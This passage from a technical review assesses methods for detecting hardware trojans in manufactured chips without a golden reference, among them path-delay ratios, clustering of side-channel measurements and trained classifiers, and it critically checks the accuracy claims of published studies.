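With process variation gone, measurement noise limits what the tester can detect. The tester can reduce this noise by controlling the temperature and averaging many recordings. Each recording has to begin from power-on so that the trojan starts from the same point every time. Otherwise, averaging would blur the difference the tester is looking for.

The test designs had about 20,000 gates, and a modern processor has many thousands of times that number. A larger chip draws more current, and small fluctuations in that current can hide a trojan of the same size. The researchers suggest activating one region at a time and measuring at several supply pins, as in the earlier region method.

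Large chips are harder to compare this way than the small designs, because the tester has to restore every storage element that affects the current, including caches and other memories. Some circuits are also meant to behave differently each time. A true hardware random number generator would produce two different recordings, so the tester would have to switch it off or exclude it, even though it is one of the circuits an attacker would most like to alter.

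### Comparing two similar paths

Delay measurements can reveal some trojans that the temporal method misses, because an inserted gate slows its path even if the trojan has no memory. Yoshimizu's *Hardware Trojan Detection By Symmetry Breaking In Path Delays* uses pairs of paths that pass through the same arrangement of transistors and should therefore have the same delay. Such pairs are common where a chip handles the bits of a number in parallel with identical circuits, and they also occur by chance.

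His first example was a circuit with six gates. Four input combinations gave two delays that should match, and the paths together covered ten of the circuit's eleven connection points. He simulated two trojans that each changed the output for just one input combination, and both made the delays differ. He then put a 160-gate circuit on an FPGA and detected a trojan made of a single AND gate that was never triggered.

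Yoshimizu points out that matching paths don't exist everywhere in a chip, so comparing them can't be a complete test. If both paths pass through the altered point, the trojan slows both equally and the comparison doesn't reveal it. He also didn't consider how layout and wiring affect delay. Two paths with identical gates can have wires of different lengths, and then their delays won't match even in a clean chip.

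Esirci and Bayrakci, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Based on Correlated Path Delays in Defiance of Variations*, don't require equal delays. They use the ratio:

R = delay of suspect path / delay of comparison path

Suppose the suspect path takes 400 picoseconds and the comparison path 500, so R is 0.80. On a die that is 10% slower, the delays are 440 and 550, and R is still 0.80. If a trojan adds 45 picoseconds to the suspect path on the first die, R rises to 0.89.

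For each wire that a trojan might have altered, the program chooses the shortest path through it, because any delay the trojan adds is then a larger share of the total. It divides the layout into a grid and looks for other paths whose gates lie in the same squares, since neighbouring gates tend to vary together. It then picks the one whose delay follows the suspect path's most closely across simulated chips.

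Esirci and Bayrakci ran 27 experiments, covering three wires in each of nine public test circuits. Each experiment simulated 1,000 chips, half of them with a two-gate trojan. For one wire, the delays of clean and infected chips overlapped so much that rejecting every infected chip would have meant rejecting almost all the clean ones, but the ratios separated the two groups completely.

The dividing line in their plots is the one that gives the fewest errors, and finding it requires knowing which chips are infected. A buyer doesn't know that, so they would have to calculate the normal ratio from a simulation, which again depends on the foundry's data, or measure it on chips they already trust.

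### Coverage and the choice of pairs

*Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* is more explicit about where the threshold comes from. It plots one path's delay against the other's. When process variation makes the whole chip faster or slower, a clean chip's point moves along a straight line, but a trojan on one path pushes the point off that line. The tester flags the chip if its point is too far from the line. The line comes from the design, and the acceptable distance comes from simulations that use the foundry's own model of process variation.

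If no matching path exists, the designer can create one by adding gates to another path. The researchers simulated 500 clean and 500 infected chips for each of nine circuits and reported the results for each circuit's worst pair of paths. The table shows the results for five of the circuits.

| Circuit | Gates | Wires covered | Added area | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1355 | 188 | 50.6% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
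| c1908 | 119 | 11.3% | 14.2% | 99% | 3% |
| c3540 | 377 | 55.5% | 3.1% | 100% | 0% |
| c5315 | 556 | 3.8% | 1.2% | 100% | 3% |
| c7552 | 659 | 7.6% | 0.6% | 100% | 0% |

The detection rates apply only to trojans on the wires the researchers protected. They chose wires that rarely change value because they expected a stealthy attacker to use those. Such wires are good inputs for a trigger, but an attacker can put the payload wherever it does the most harm. In the two largest circuits, the researchers left more than 92% of the wires unprotected.

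The false-alarm rates are for single pairs, but a chip has to pass the test for every pair. The c5315 circuit has ten pairs. If all of them had the worst pair's rate of 3%, and the errors were independent, about 26% of clean chips would fail. Few chips in a real batch may be infected, in which case most of the chips that fail would be clean.

*Latch-Based Structure* (Zarrinchian and Zamani, 2017) moved the comparison onto the chip itself. According to the 2022 researchers, two paths with a known difference in delay feed a latch, a small storage element whose output depends on which signal arrives first. A trojan that slows the faster path can change that output. The researchers object that process variation can also change the order of arrival and cause many false alarms, and that the extra circuitry takes up space.

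An attacker who knows which two paths the tester will compare can slow both. The 2022 researchers consider this highly unlikely, estimating the chance of guessing the right pair at between about one in 190,000 and one in 8 million, depending on the circuit. But a foundry doesn't have to guess, because the published procedure always selects the closest matching pair on the layout. The foundry has the layout, so it could run the same program. The tester could counter this by choosing the pairs at random after the chips come back, but some of the paired paths would then be farther apart and vary less similarly.

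## Can statistics find a trojan with no clean example?

A tester with no clean example can measure many chips of the same design and look for a few that differ from the rest, or for two separate groups. The tester can also record a single chip's emissions and look for a second pattern of behaviour. Both methods can find some trojans, but comparing chips can't reveal a trojan that all of them contain, and studying one chip's emissions works only if the tester knows what normal emissions look like.

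### Looking for chips that differ from the rest

An outlier test calculates how far each chip lies from the centre of the batch. With one measurement x per chip, such as supply current, the distance is:

z = (x − batch average) / batch standard deviation

The tester might flag any chip more than three standard deviations from the average.

With several measurements per chip, the tester can use the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for measurements that vary together:

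D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of a chip's measurements, μ is the list of batch averages, and Σ is a table of how the measurements vary together. Fast chips usually draw more current than slow ones, so a high current isn't suspicious in a fast chip, but the same current gives a slow chip a much larger D.

Clustering divides the chips into groups instead of measuring their distance from a single centre. K-means, which Bao and colleagues used to sort reverse-engineering data, is a common method. It can separate infected chips from clean ones even when half the chips are infected.

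### The same trojan in 3, 50 and 100 chips

Suppose a buyer receives 100 chips. Clean chips of this design draw an average of 100 milliamperes while running a test program, with a standard deviation of 1 milliampere, and a trojan adds 6 milliamperes. The tester doesn't know these figures and has only the 100 readings.

| Infected chips | Batch average | Batch standard deviation | Distance of a typical infected chip from the average | What the tester sees |
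|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100.2 | 1.4 | 4.1 standard deviations | Three chips well above the others |
| 50 | 103.0 | 3.2 | 0.9 standard deviations | Two groups, centred on 100 and 106 |
| 100 | 106.0 | 1.0 | 0 | One ordinary group |

An outlier test works well when three chips are infected. As the number rises, the infected chips pull the average towards themselves and increase the standard deviation, so they start to hide each other. If a fraction f of the chips is infected and the trojan's effect is d clean standard deviations, a typical infected chip lies at:

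z = (1 − f)d / √(1 + f(1 − f)d²)

With d = 6, eight infected chips are enough to bring z down to 2.9, just under the limit. Using the median and a measure of spread that ignores extreme values helps, but only if most of the chips are clean.

When 50 chips are infected, the outlier test finds nothing, but clustering finds two groups. The readings don't show which group is clean, because the higher current in one group might come from a trojan's extra circuitry or from a legitimate change in the manufacturing process halfway through the order.

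When all 100 are infected, the batch looks just like a clean batch from a process that makes slightly leaky transistors. Any comparison between two chips subtracts the trojan's contribution, t:

(x₁ + t) − (x₂ + t) = x₁ − x₂

When every chip carries the trojan, measuring more chips, or measuring them more precisely, doesn't help. The tester needs to know how much power a clean chip should draw, which requires a simulation, a golden chip or some other outside reference. This is a serious gap because the easiest attack, altering the mask, infects every chip.

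### Measuring a chip with reflected radio waves

A dormant trojan has such a small effect that clustering needs a sensitive measurement to detect it. In 2019, Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology introduced one in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*. One probe sends a radio wave of about 3 gigahertz at the chip, and another records the reflection. When transistors switch, they change the chip's impedance (its opposition to alternating current), which changes the strength of the reflection.

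A trojan's trigger monitors signals in the main circuit, so some of its gates switch even while the payload is dormant. Each switch draws a brief burst of current, but the resulting change in impedance is easier to detect because it lasts for the rest of the clock cycle. The tester measures the reflection at multiples of the clock frequency, called harmonics, and divides each harmonic's strength by the previous one's. Moving the probe closer strengthens every harmonic by the same factor, so the ratios don't change.

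The 2019 method still used a golden chip. The researchers measured one clean FPGA board repeatedly and calculated the mean and standard deviation of each ratio. For every other board, they added up the differences between its ratios, R, and those means:

D = Σ |R − mean|

A board counted as infected if D exceeded the sum of the standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed, the average difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, so a clean board should score about 80% of the threshold.

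They tested nine other boards with a clean encryption circuit and with three infected versions, and measured each combination 20 times. All 720 decisions were correct, although they came from only nine boards. The same analysis of the chip's ordinary electromagnetic emissions detected only 15% of the dormant trojans when no false alarms were allowed. The reflections reliably revealed a trigger that took up 0.15% of the encryption circuit, but accuracy fell significantly for one that took up 0.08%.

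### Sorting 100 boards into groups

A year later, Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel for Hardware Trojan Detection*, removed the golden chip. They loaded each of 100 FPGA boards at random with a clean or an infected design and kept every trojan dormant. The method has five steps:

1. Measure the first 40 harmonics in each board's reflection and calculate the 39 ratios between neighbouring harmonics.
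2. Use principal component analysis to reduce the ratios to 10 or 12 numbers that preserve nearly all of the signal.
3. Run K-means with six centres, deliberately more than the expected number of groups.
4. Merge the centres that are close together. The program lists the distance from each centre to its two nearest neighbours, takes the average and links any two centres that are closer than that. Centres with a chain of links between them count as one group.
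5. Take apart one chip from each remaining group and apply the result to the whole group.

The researchers tested the method on nine trojans in three circuits: an encryption circuit, a small microcontroller and a serial-port controller. The triggers were between 0.27% and 1.53% of the size of the clean circuit. The method separated every clean board from every infected one, and did so again after the researchers shrank one trigger to 0.19%. This is strong evidence that the measurement works despite real differences between chips, which simulations may understate. However, 0.19% of a chip with 100 million transistors is still 190,000 transistors.

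Every batch they reported mixed clean and infected boards, like the 50-chip case. They describe the cases where all or none of the chips are infected but report no test of either, so it is unclear how often a clean batch would split into groups. The distance limit in step 4 comes from the batch itself, so if 100 clean boards are nearly identical except for a few slightly unusual ones, those few could form a separate group. The buyer would lose only one more chip to that kind of false alarm.

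If every board is infected, clustering should produce a single group. The laboratory then takes one chip apart and finds the trojan, provided its inspection method can reveal it. In this case, detection depends entirely on the laboratory and the design file, not on the clustering.

Clustering is much more useful in a mixed batch. If ten of 100 chips are infected, an inspector must examine 25 random chips to have 95% confidence of finding at least one infected chip. If clustering has correctly divided the batch into two groups, the inspector needs to examine only two chips, one from each group.

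The method therefore needs no golden chip, but it still needs a reference. According to an online summary of *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique*, the technique can identify trojaned chips in a mixed population "without any trusted reference". The program can divide the chips into groups without a reference, but it can't label the groups as clean or infected. The researchers calculated the accuracy using their own records of which boards were infected. A buyer has to get the labels from a laboratory that compares the sampled chips with a trusted design.

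Nguyen's 2020 dissertation, *New side-channel and techniques for hardware trojan detection*, describes the clustering more modestly, as an aid to reverse engineering. It also presents a separate method that works without a golden chip, using models of the circuit's impedance as the reference.

### When the groups are not pure

Taking apart one chip per group is safe only if no group mixes clean and infected chips, and other clustering studies have been less accurate. Bian, Xue and Wang had already tried clustering unlabelled chips in *A Novel Golden Models-Free Hardware Trojan Detection Technique Using Unsupervised Clustering Analysis*. A related study by the same research group reached 93.75% accuracy, but Nguyen and colleagues criticise it for covering only two FPGAs.

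In *AI-Enabled Image Processing Approach for Efficient Clustering and Identification of Hardware Trojans*, Ghimire, Alkurdi and colleagues (2026) placed ring oscillators at 32 points on an FPGA. A trojan's activity lowers the supply voltage nearby and slows the oscillators there. The researchers plotted each oscillator's frequency over time and used a program to group the plots by appearance. They report 95% accuracy and also propose reverse-engineering one sample from each group.

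An error rate of 5% can do more damage here than in an ordinary test. If one chip in 20 is in the wrong group, the laboratory has a 5% chance of picking such a chip and mislabeling the whole group. Taking apart three chips and using the majority result reduces that chance to about 0.7%.

In an earlier study, *A Golden-Free Unsupervised ML-Assisted Security Approach for Detection of IC Hardware Trojans*, Ghimire, Alkurdi and colleagues (2024) used custom chips made in a 90-nanometre process, which are more realistic than FPGAs. They had two clean samples and 23 infected ones for each chip, and report 93% accuracy. If that figure weights every sample equally, labelling every sample as infected would have scored 92%. A tester who assumed that the larger group was clean would have got the labels backwards.

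### Looking for a second pattern in one chip

Tahghigh and Salmani, of Howard University, look for patterns within a single chip's emissions. They proposed a detector based on Gaussian mixture models in a 2024 paper, *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Manufactured Chips without Reference*, and followed it with three papers on electromagnetic emissions in 2026.

A Gaussian mixture model treats a set of measurements as a blend of several bell-shaped distributions, called components. With k components, the model is:

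p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + π_k N(x; μ_k, σ_k²)

Here p(x) is the probability density at x. Each component N has a mean μ, a variance σ² and a share π of the measurements. A program adjusts these values until the model fits the data as well as possible. It then calculates the probability that each measurement belongs to each component, whereas K-means assigns each one to a single group.

More components can always make the fit at least as good, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. Tahghigh and Salmani use the Bayesian information criterion:

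BIC = q ln n − 2 ln L

Here q is the number of values the program can adjust, n is the number of measurements, and L is the likelihood of the data under the model. A lower BIC is better, so an extra component is worth adding only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty for its extra values.

### Trojans that switch on during the test

*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* applies the model to trojans with triggers. The researchers put an encryption circuit on an FPGA and scanned the surface with a small probe to find the most active spot. They recorded the emissions there while the circuit ran 1,000 encryptions. They turned each recording into a picture of its frequencies over time, and used an image-recognition network and principal component analysis to reduce each picture to one number. A mixture model then sorted the 1,000 numbers into groups.

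The largest cluster counts as normal. The decision depends mainly on ΔBIC (the improvement in BIC from using more than one component) and β (the average probability that a recording falls outside the largest cluster). The chip is suspect with high confidence if ΔBIC is at least 10 and β is at least 0.30. If β is between 0.20 and 0.30, the tester needs further evidence, such as a wide separation between the clusters. A chip with β below 0.20 passes.

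| Circuit | ΔBIC | β | Separation of the clusters (Mahalanobis distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −19 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks the key after a sequence of inputs | 2,760 | 0.495 | 10.5 |
| Leaks the key, triggered twice | 3,251 | 0.397 | 10.3 |
| Disables encryption on one input | 194 | 0.212 | 3.2 |
| Disables encryption on any of several inputs | 135 | 0.352 | 3.0 |

This method fits the label "reference-free" better than most, because the tester needs no clean chip, design file or simulation. But the tester has to assume that a clean chip's recordings form a single cluster. That is plausible for an encryption circuit, which performs the same steps on every input, and the one clean circuit in the experiment behaved this way. A general-purpose processor switches between different kinds of work, so its recordings could well form several clusters even if it is clean. Temporal self-referencing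 avoids this problem by repeating the same work, but it needs the design files.

The assumption that the largest cluster is normal barely held for the first trojan, which started leaking halfway through the test and accounted for 49.55% of the recordings. If it had started a little earlier, its recordings would have counted as normal and the clean ones as abnormal. The tester would still have raised an alarm, because any large second cluster is suspicious. But if the trojan had been active for 90% of the test, the clean recordings would have made up only a tenth of the total, too few for an alarm.

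Trojans that are rarely active are a bigger problem. The researchers expect triggered trojans to appear in only 2% to 5% of recordings, far below the 20% their rule requires. The trojan that disabled encryption on one input was active in just 106 of the 1,000 encryptions. If the model had sorted the recordings perfectly, β would have been 0.106 and the chip would have passed. β reached 0.212 only because the model put roughly 100 clean recordings in the suspicious cluster.

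The researchers also knew the triggers and used them to activate the trojans. The experiment shows that an active trojan can visibly change a chip's emissions, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger still has to activate the trojan.

### Trojans that never switch off

An always-on trojan affects every recording, so sorting the recordings can't separate infected ones from clean ones. The same problem arises when every chip in a batch is infected.

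In *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) look instead at how the emissions change with the time scale of the analysis. They collected 500 recordings with and without a trojan that constantly leaks the encryption key. They divided the recordings into short windows, measured how steady each frequency was across repeated runs, and counted the components a mixture model needed to describe the result. Then they repeated the analysis with longer windows.

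They expect the number of components to change with window length in a clean circuit, because short and long windows capture different phases of its work. A trojan that is always active should keep the count steadier. In their experiment, the clean circuit needed more components with short windows than with long ones. The infected circuit needed fewer overall, and only about three over the middle range of window lengths.

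They set no fixed threshold and judged the infected circuit by comparing it with the clean one. A tester with an unknown chip would have only one set of counts and would have to decide how steady they must be to suggest a trojan.

In *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels* (2026), the same researchers added a second trojan, a ring oscillator of 101 gates that runs independently of the encryption circuit. They capped the model at ten components and measured how often it reached the cap and how much the number of components varied between runs. The clean circuit rarely reached the cap, and its count varied more. With the key-leaking trojan, the count stayed near ten at every window length. With the ring oscillator, the count was high for short windows and gradually fell as they lengthened.

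These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Both key-leaking trojans came from the same public design, but the count settled at about three in one paper and about ten in the other. A count that fell as the windows grew longer indicated a clean circuit in the first paper but the ring oscillator in the second.

Tahghigh and Salmani argue that the number of components matters less than whether that number changes naturally across window lengths, and they found the same trends when they capped it at 8 and at 12. But in both papers, the idea of natural change comes from a clean version of the same encryption circuit. Calling these two methods "reference-free" is therefore misleading, at least until someone has tested enough clean designs to show what those designs have in common.

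## Do trained classifiers do without a reference?

A tester can also train a classifier on examples labelled clean or trojaned, then use it to check a new design or chip. Researchers often call such classifiers golden-free because the tester needs no clean copy of the item under test. But the classifier learns what "clean" means from the labels, so the tester has to trust whoever supplied them.

### How labels replace the golden chip

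Clustering and outlier tests work on unlabelled measurements. A supervised classifier starts with pairs instead: a list of features, x, and a label, y, which is 1 for a trojaned example and 0 for a clean one. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, calculates the probability that an example is trojaned as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w gives each feature a weight and b shifts the result up or down. Training means adjusting w and b to reduce a penalty, added up over all the examples:

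penalty = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Suppose the program calculates p = 0.9 for an infected chip. The penalty is 0.11 if the chip is labelled infected, but 2.30 if it is wrongly labelled clean. In the second case, the program changes the weights so that it calculates a lower p for similar chips. A wrong label has the same effect on neural networks, although they have many more weights.

A tester who trains a classifier on real chips therefore needs some that a laboratory has confirmed to be clean, and those are golden chips. In *Application of Machine Learning in Hardware Trojan Detection*, Kundu, Meng and Basu (2021) compare methods and record whether each one needs labelled training data in a column headed "Golden Design Required". Higher accuracy may be why researchers want labels. In the same comparison, supervised programs were 85% to 99% accurate on data about the traffic between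 a chip's processor cores, while unsupervised ones were 50% to 87% accurate.

### Two meanings of "golden-free"

Some classifiers examine a design file before manufacture and look for circuitry that resembles a trojan, such as a gate that combines many signals and rarely switches. For these classifiers, "golden-free" means the tester has no clean version of the design. Gaikwad, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing*, explain that the buyer of a ready-made circuit block usually gets only a specification to check it against. Side-channel tests don't help, because the untrusted vendor also defines the block's normal delay and power.

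The term "golden-chip-free" can be applied loosely. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) uses it for a 2025 contest in finding trojans in netlists, although the organiser, the design-software company Cadence, gave participants labelled netlists both with and without trojans.

Other classifiers examine measurements of finished chips. For these, "golden-free" means that the tester needs no golden chip during the test, though training may have used one.

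Classifiers that examine finished chips can find a change made at the foundry, but classifiers that examine design files can do so only if a laboratory first recovers a netlist from a finished chip. Design-file classifiers are more useful for checking a design before it becomes the reference for other tests.

### Learning from circuit graphs

A netlist is naturally a graph, with gates and signals as nodes and connections as edges. Yasaei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to classify whole designs from such graphs. Each node starts with a list of numbers that records its type. In every layer of the network, each node's list is combined with those of its neighbours:

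X_next = σ(A · X · W)

Here X holds all the nodes' lists, A records which nodes are connected (scaled by how many neighbours each has), W holds the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple non-linear function. After three layers, a node's list reflects circuitry up to three steps away. The network then keeps the 60% of nodes it scores as most important and uses them to label the design clean or infected.

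The researchers started with 34 trojans in three public circuits: an encryption circuit, a small processor and a serial-port controller. They added other circuits and put some of the same trojans into two of them, which gave 47 clean and 85 infected designs. They held out all versions of one circuit at a time and trained the network on the rest. On netlists, the network found 84% of the infected designs, and 91% of the designs it flagged were infected. On the original design code, which is shorter and easier to interpret, the figures were 97% and 92%.

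Holding out whole circuits makes this a fairly demanding test. Yasaei and colleagues say the trojans were also unknown to the network, but that is doubtful for the two circuits that received copied trojans, because when the researchers held out one of those circuits, the same trojans could still appear in another circuit in the training data. The clean labels came from public designs that the researchers assumed were clean.

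*Node-wise Hardware Trojan Detection Based on Graph Learning* (2021) uses a graph network to label individual nodes, which also shows an engineer where to look. The researchers held out each of 24 netlists in turn. Only 1,262 of the 621,140 nodes belonged to trojans, so labelling every node clean would have been 99.8% accurate.

### Unfamiliar circuits

Holding out one netlist may not be enough. Many researchers train and test on Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with trojans added, which contains several versions of the same circuit with different trojans. If one version is in the training data and another in the test data, the classifier has already been trained on nearly all the clean gates with correct labels, so in effect it has a golden copy of the design. Gaikwad and colleagues criticised earlier work for this overlap between training and test data.

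*Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this inflates the results. It used 16 netlists based on five circuits, in which 340 of the 49,124 gates were trojan gates. In the four circuits with more than one version, all but two of the 46,628 clean gates had the same name as a gate in another version.

They trained two common classifiers on 36 features of each gate. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, while XGBoost builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers changed only which gates they held out for testing. The table gives recall, the share of trojan gates found, and the F1 score, which combines recall (R) with precision (P, the share of flagged gates that belong to a trojan) as 2PR / (P + R).

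| Gates held out for testing | Random forest: recall | F1 | XGBoost: recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all gates | 85.4% | 0.914 | 93.7% | 0.946 |
| One netlist | 57.4% | 0.636 | 72.8% | 0.732 |
| Every version of one circuit | 39.1% | 0.460 | 54.9% | 0.464 |

On an unfamiliar circuit, the random forest missed about 60% of the trojan gates. False alarms increased too, from 0.11% to 0.74% of clean gates for XGBoost. At that rate, a design with ten million gates would have about 74,000 false alarms.

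Results also varied between circuits. The classifiers found at least 92% of the trojan gates in one held-out circuit and at most 20% in another. Xiao and colleagues stress that five circuits are too few to predict performance on other designs, but the scores fell for all five.

Better features may close part of the gap. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, used only five features per gate. Even with a random split, their best classifier found 50 of 72 trojan gates and raised 54 false alarms. They also cite SALTY, Mahfuz and colleagues' graph network with 125 features. With whole circuit families held out of training, it reportedly found 98.47% of trojan gates and correctly passed 98.14% of clean gates. But if trojan gates were as rare as in Xiao and colleagues' netlists, only about a quarter of the gates it flagged would belong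 to a trojan.

### Unfamiliar trojans

When Xiao and colleagues held out a circuit, they also held out the trojans in it, so their experiment can't show whether the circuit or the trojans were harder to recognise. An attacker can choose a new trojan more easily than a new circuit, and can test it against published detectors first. Yasaei and colleagues describe how new trojans have already evaded methods that used fixed rules. FANCI, which looked for wires with unusually little influence on the circuit, caught trojans that had evaded an earlier method. Other researchers then designed DeTrust, a new class of trojans that FANCI missed.

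Training on many examples doesn't remove this weakness. Pan and Mishra warn in *TD-Zero* that trained detectors can perform unacceptably on new circuits with unseen trojans. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) found that leading graph-learning detectors failed on trojans hidden in designs much larger than the usual public ones.

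Gaikwad and colleagues avoid the need for trusted designs by training a classifier on the suspect design itself. They label every wire in it clean, although some may belong to a trojan. They then use software to insert many known trojans and label the wires of those trojans as trojaned. If the attacker's trojan resembles the inserted ones, the many correct labels should outweigh the few wrong ones, and the classifier will flag the attacker's wires despite their clean labels.

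Training the classifier on the circuit it will classify also solves the problem of unfamiliar circuits. But the tester now relies on the collection of inserted trojans. If the attacker's trojan looks different from all of them, the only examples of it in the training data are labeled "clean".

### Transfer learning on finished chips

Labelled measurements of finished chips are harder to get than labelled netlists. Faezi, Yasaei and Al Faruque (2021), in *HTnet*, took most of their labels from other chips, a technique called transfer learning. Yasaei (2021), in *Golden chip-Free Hardware Trojan Detection through Side-Channel Analysis using Machine Learning*, a master's thesis, explains the procedure:

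1. Load known trojans into an encryption circuit on an FPGA. Record its power consumption and electromagnetic emissions while each trojan is dormant and while it is active.
2. Train a neural network to distinguish the dormant recordings from the active ones.
3. Retrain the network on recordings of the new chip during its factory tests. The adjustments are a thousand times smaller than before, so the network keeps most of what it has learned.
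4. Monitor the chip in use. The network reduces each recording to 32 numbers, and a separate program raises an alarm if they differ too much from those recorded during the tests.

The third step assumes that any trojan stays dormant during testing. The reference is therefore the chip's own earlier behaviour, as in temporal self-referencing, and the chip may already have contained a dormant trojan then. The method can't detect a trojan that is always active, and a buyer can't use it to decide whether to install a chip. It raises an alarm only after a trojan starts to act, which may be too late if the trojan leaks a key.

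In Yasaei's tests, with labelled recordings of both states and power measurements alone, the network averaged 90% accuracy over 12 trojans (range 71% to 100%). Without labels for the new chip, the best version averaged 93.7%. This second test covered only five trojans and added electromagnetic measurements, so its higher average doesn't mean that labels are unnecessary. A fairer comparison is with the same alarm program on raw recordings, which averaged 84.4%, so the earlier training helped.

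All 12 trojans were in the same encryption circuit. These results therefore don't show how well the network would transfer to a different one.

### What "clean" meant in two 2026 papers

Two papers from July 2026 use recordings that the same group published. In *PATCH-FFT*, Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026) aim to detect dormant trojans. Their program converts each power recording into the strengths of 1,251 frequencies, because a trojan's counter or shift register can add a regular rhythm that is hard to see in the raw signal. It then divides the frequencies into 79 patches and passes them to a transformer, a type of neural network that learns how distant parts of its input relate to each other.

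The researchers trained a separate model for each of eight trojans. They shuffled about 20,000 recordings per trojan and used 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. Average accuracy was 89.56% for dormant trojans and 92.31% for active ones. Each model's training and test recordings came from the same FPGA with the same trojan, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar circuits, trojans or chips. Because each model is trained on one trojan, a buyer would also need to know which trojan to train for before testing a chip.

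Senevirathne and Rezaei write that their method needs golden chips "only during training". Even that may be too generous, because their clean class consists of recordings labelled "TrojanDisabled". According to Yasaei's thesis, the circuit in those recordings still contained the trojan, with its trigger switched off. In the dormant test, the recordings in the other class had the trigger switched on. The result therefore shows that the model can often detect whether a trojan's trigger is switched on, but doesn't show that it can detect whether a chip contains a trojan.

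Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026), in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, train a model to predict a chip's next power reading from the previous 50. The model keeps an internal state, h, that changes continuously with the measured signal, X:

h(t) = h(t₀) + ∫ f(h(s)) dX(s)

Here f is a neural network, and the integral runs from t₀ to t. The researchers trained the model only on recordings they describe as trojan-free, so a large prediction error suggests unusual behaviour. They still needed labelled recordings with and without trojans to decide how large an error should count as a sign of a trojan.

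The test for dormant trojans used clean recordings with added random noise instead of recordings of a real dormant trojan. Accuracy was 55.7% when the noise was 1% of peak power, 80.2% at 3% and 92.2% at 5%. These figures show how much disturbance the model can detect, but they are weak evidence that it can detect trojans, which change a chip's power in a more regular way. A model that treats noise as a trojan might also flag a clean chip measured with noisier equipment.

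The source of the clean recordings is uncertain here too. Yasaei, Faezi and Al Faruque write in *Hardware Trojan Power & EM Side-Channel dataset* that they took all the power measurements with a trojan present, either inactive or activated. If that includes the recordings used for training, the model learned to treat a dormant trojan as part of normal behaviour.

### A different production lot

A classifier trained on one lot of chips can misclassify chips from the next, even if its training labels are correct. Suppose clean chips in the first lot draw 100 milliamperes, trojaned ones draw 102, and the classifier learns a threshold of 101. If the next lot is 2% leakier, its clean chips draw 102 and are all flagged as trojaned. If it is 2% less leaky, its trojaned chips draw about 100 and pass as clean.

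None of these experiments trained a classifier on chips from one production lot and tested it on chips from another. The two July papers give different counts of the boards used for the recordings, one per trojan in *PATCH-FFT* and two in total in the other paper. Senevirathne and Rezaei imitated process variation by rescaling their test recordings and adding slow random noise. With the strongest variation, accuracy on dormant trojans fell from 89.56% to 80.42%. Their program adjusts each recording for its overall level, so the rescaling did little harm and the noise caused almost all of the loss. Real lots can also differ in ways that neither the rescaling nor the noise imitates.

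A tester could retrain the classifier for every lot, but the buyer would then have to find a trustworthy source of labelled clean chips from each lot.

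## Can a chip's outputs be checked without a clean chip?

A buyer can also check what a chip computes instead of how it is built. If chips from several suppliers give the same answer, or a trusted chip can verify the answer, the buyer may be able to rely on it without knowing which chips contain trojans. These checks can run whenever the system is in use, so nobody has to activate the trojan in advance. But they require either suppliers whose chips don't fail together or a trusted chip in the system. Most of these checks also miss a chip that leaks secrets while giving correct answers.

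### Comparing chips from different suppliers

The simplest check is to run the same task on chips from two foundries and compare the outputs. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which a trusted processor steps in if the outputs differ, for example by alerting the operator. A disagreement between two chips doesn't show which one is wrong. With three chips, the system can take a majority vote and keep running. The Boeing 777's main flight computer tolerates faults this way, according to *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017).

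*RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas et al., 2025) used a similar comparison to test eight commercial processors from three vendors. All eight use RISC-V, an open instruction set that defines what each command should do. A server sent the same short, random sequences of instructions to every processor, collected the resulting register and memory contents, and flagged any processor that differed from the majority. This revealed serious flaws within seconds or minutes. One flaw, named GhostWrite, lets any program on two of the processors write to any memory location. Three other sequences each made a processor halt.

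The researchers treat these flaws as design bugs, not trojans, but a deliberate backdoor could look the same. They found the flaws without a golden chip or a design file. A design file might not have helped, because they found that one of the manufactured processors with GhostWrite differs from its public source code.

Random instructions are unlikely to set off a trojan with a carefully chosen trigger, even at the top speed that Thomas and colleagues measured, about 59,000 instructions a second. The tester also has to ignore results that legitimately differ between processors, such as performance counters, so a trojan that altered only those results would go undetected.

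### Chips that fail together

A trojan in every chip defeats this comparison, as it does the statistical ones, because all the chips give the same wrong answer to the same input. Buying different designs from one foundry makes the attack harder, but an attacker at the foundry has all the layouts and can alter each one.

Chips from separate foundries aren't necessarily independent either. The foundries may cooperate, or the chips may contain the same purchased circuit block. Both processors with GhostWrite came from one vendor, T-Head, which supplied four of the eight processors in the test. If all four had shared the flaw and given the same result, the vote would have been a tie.

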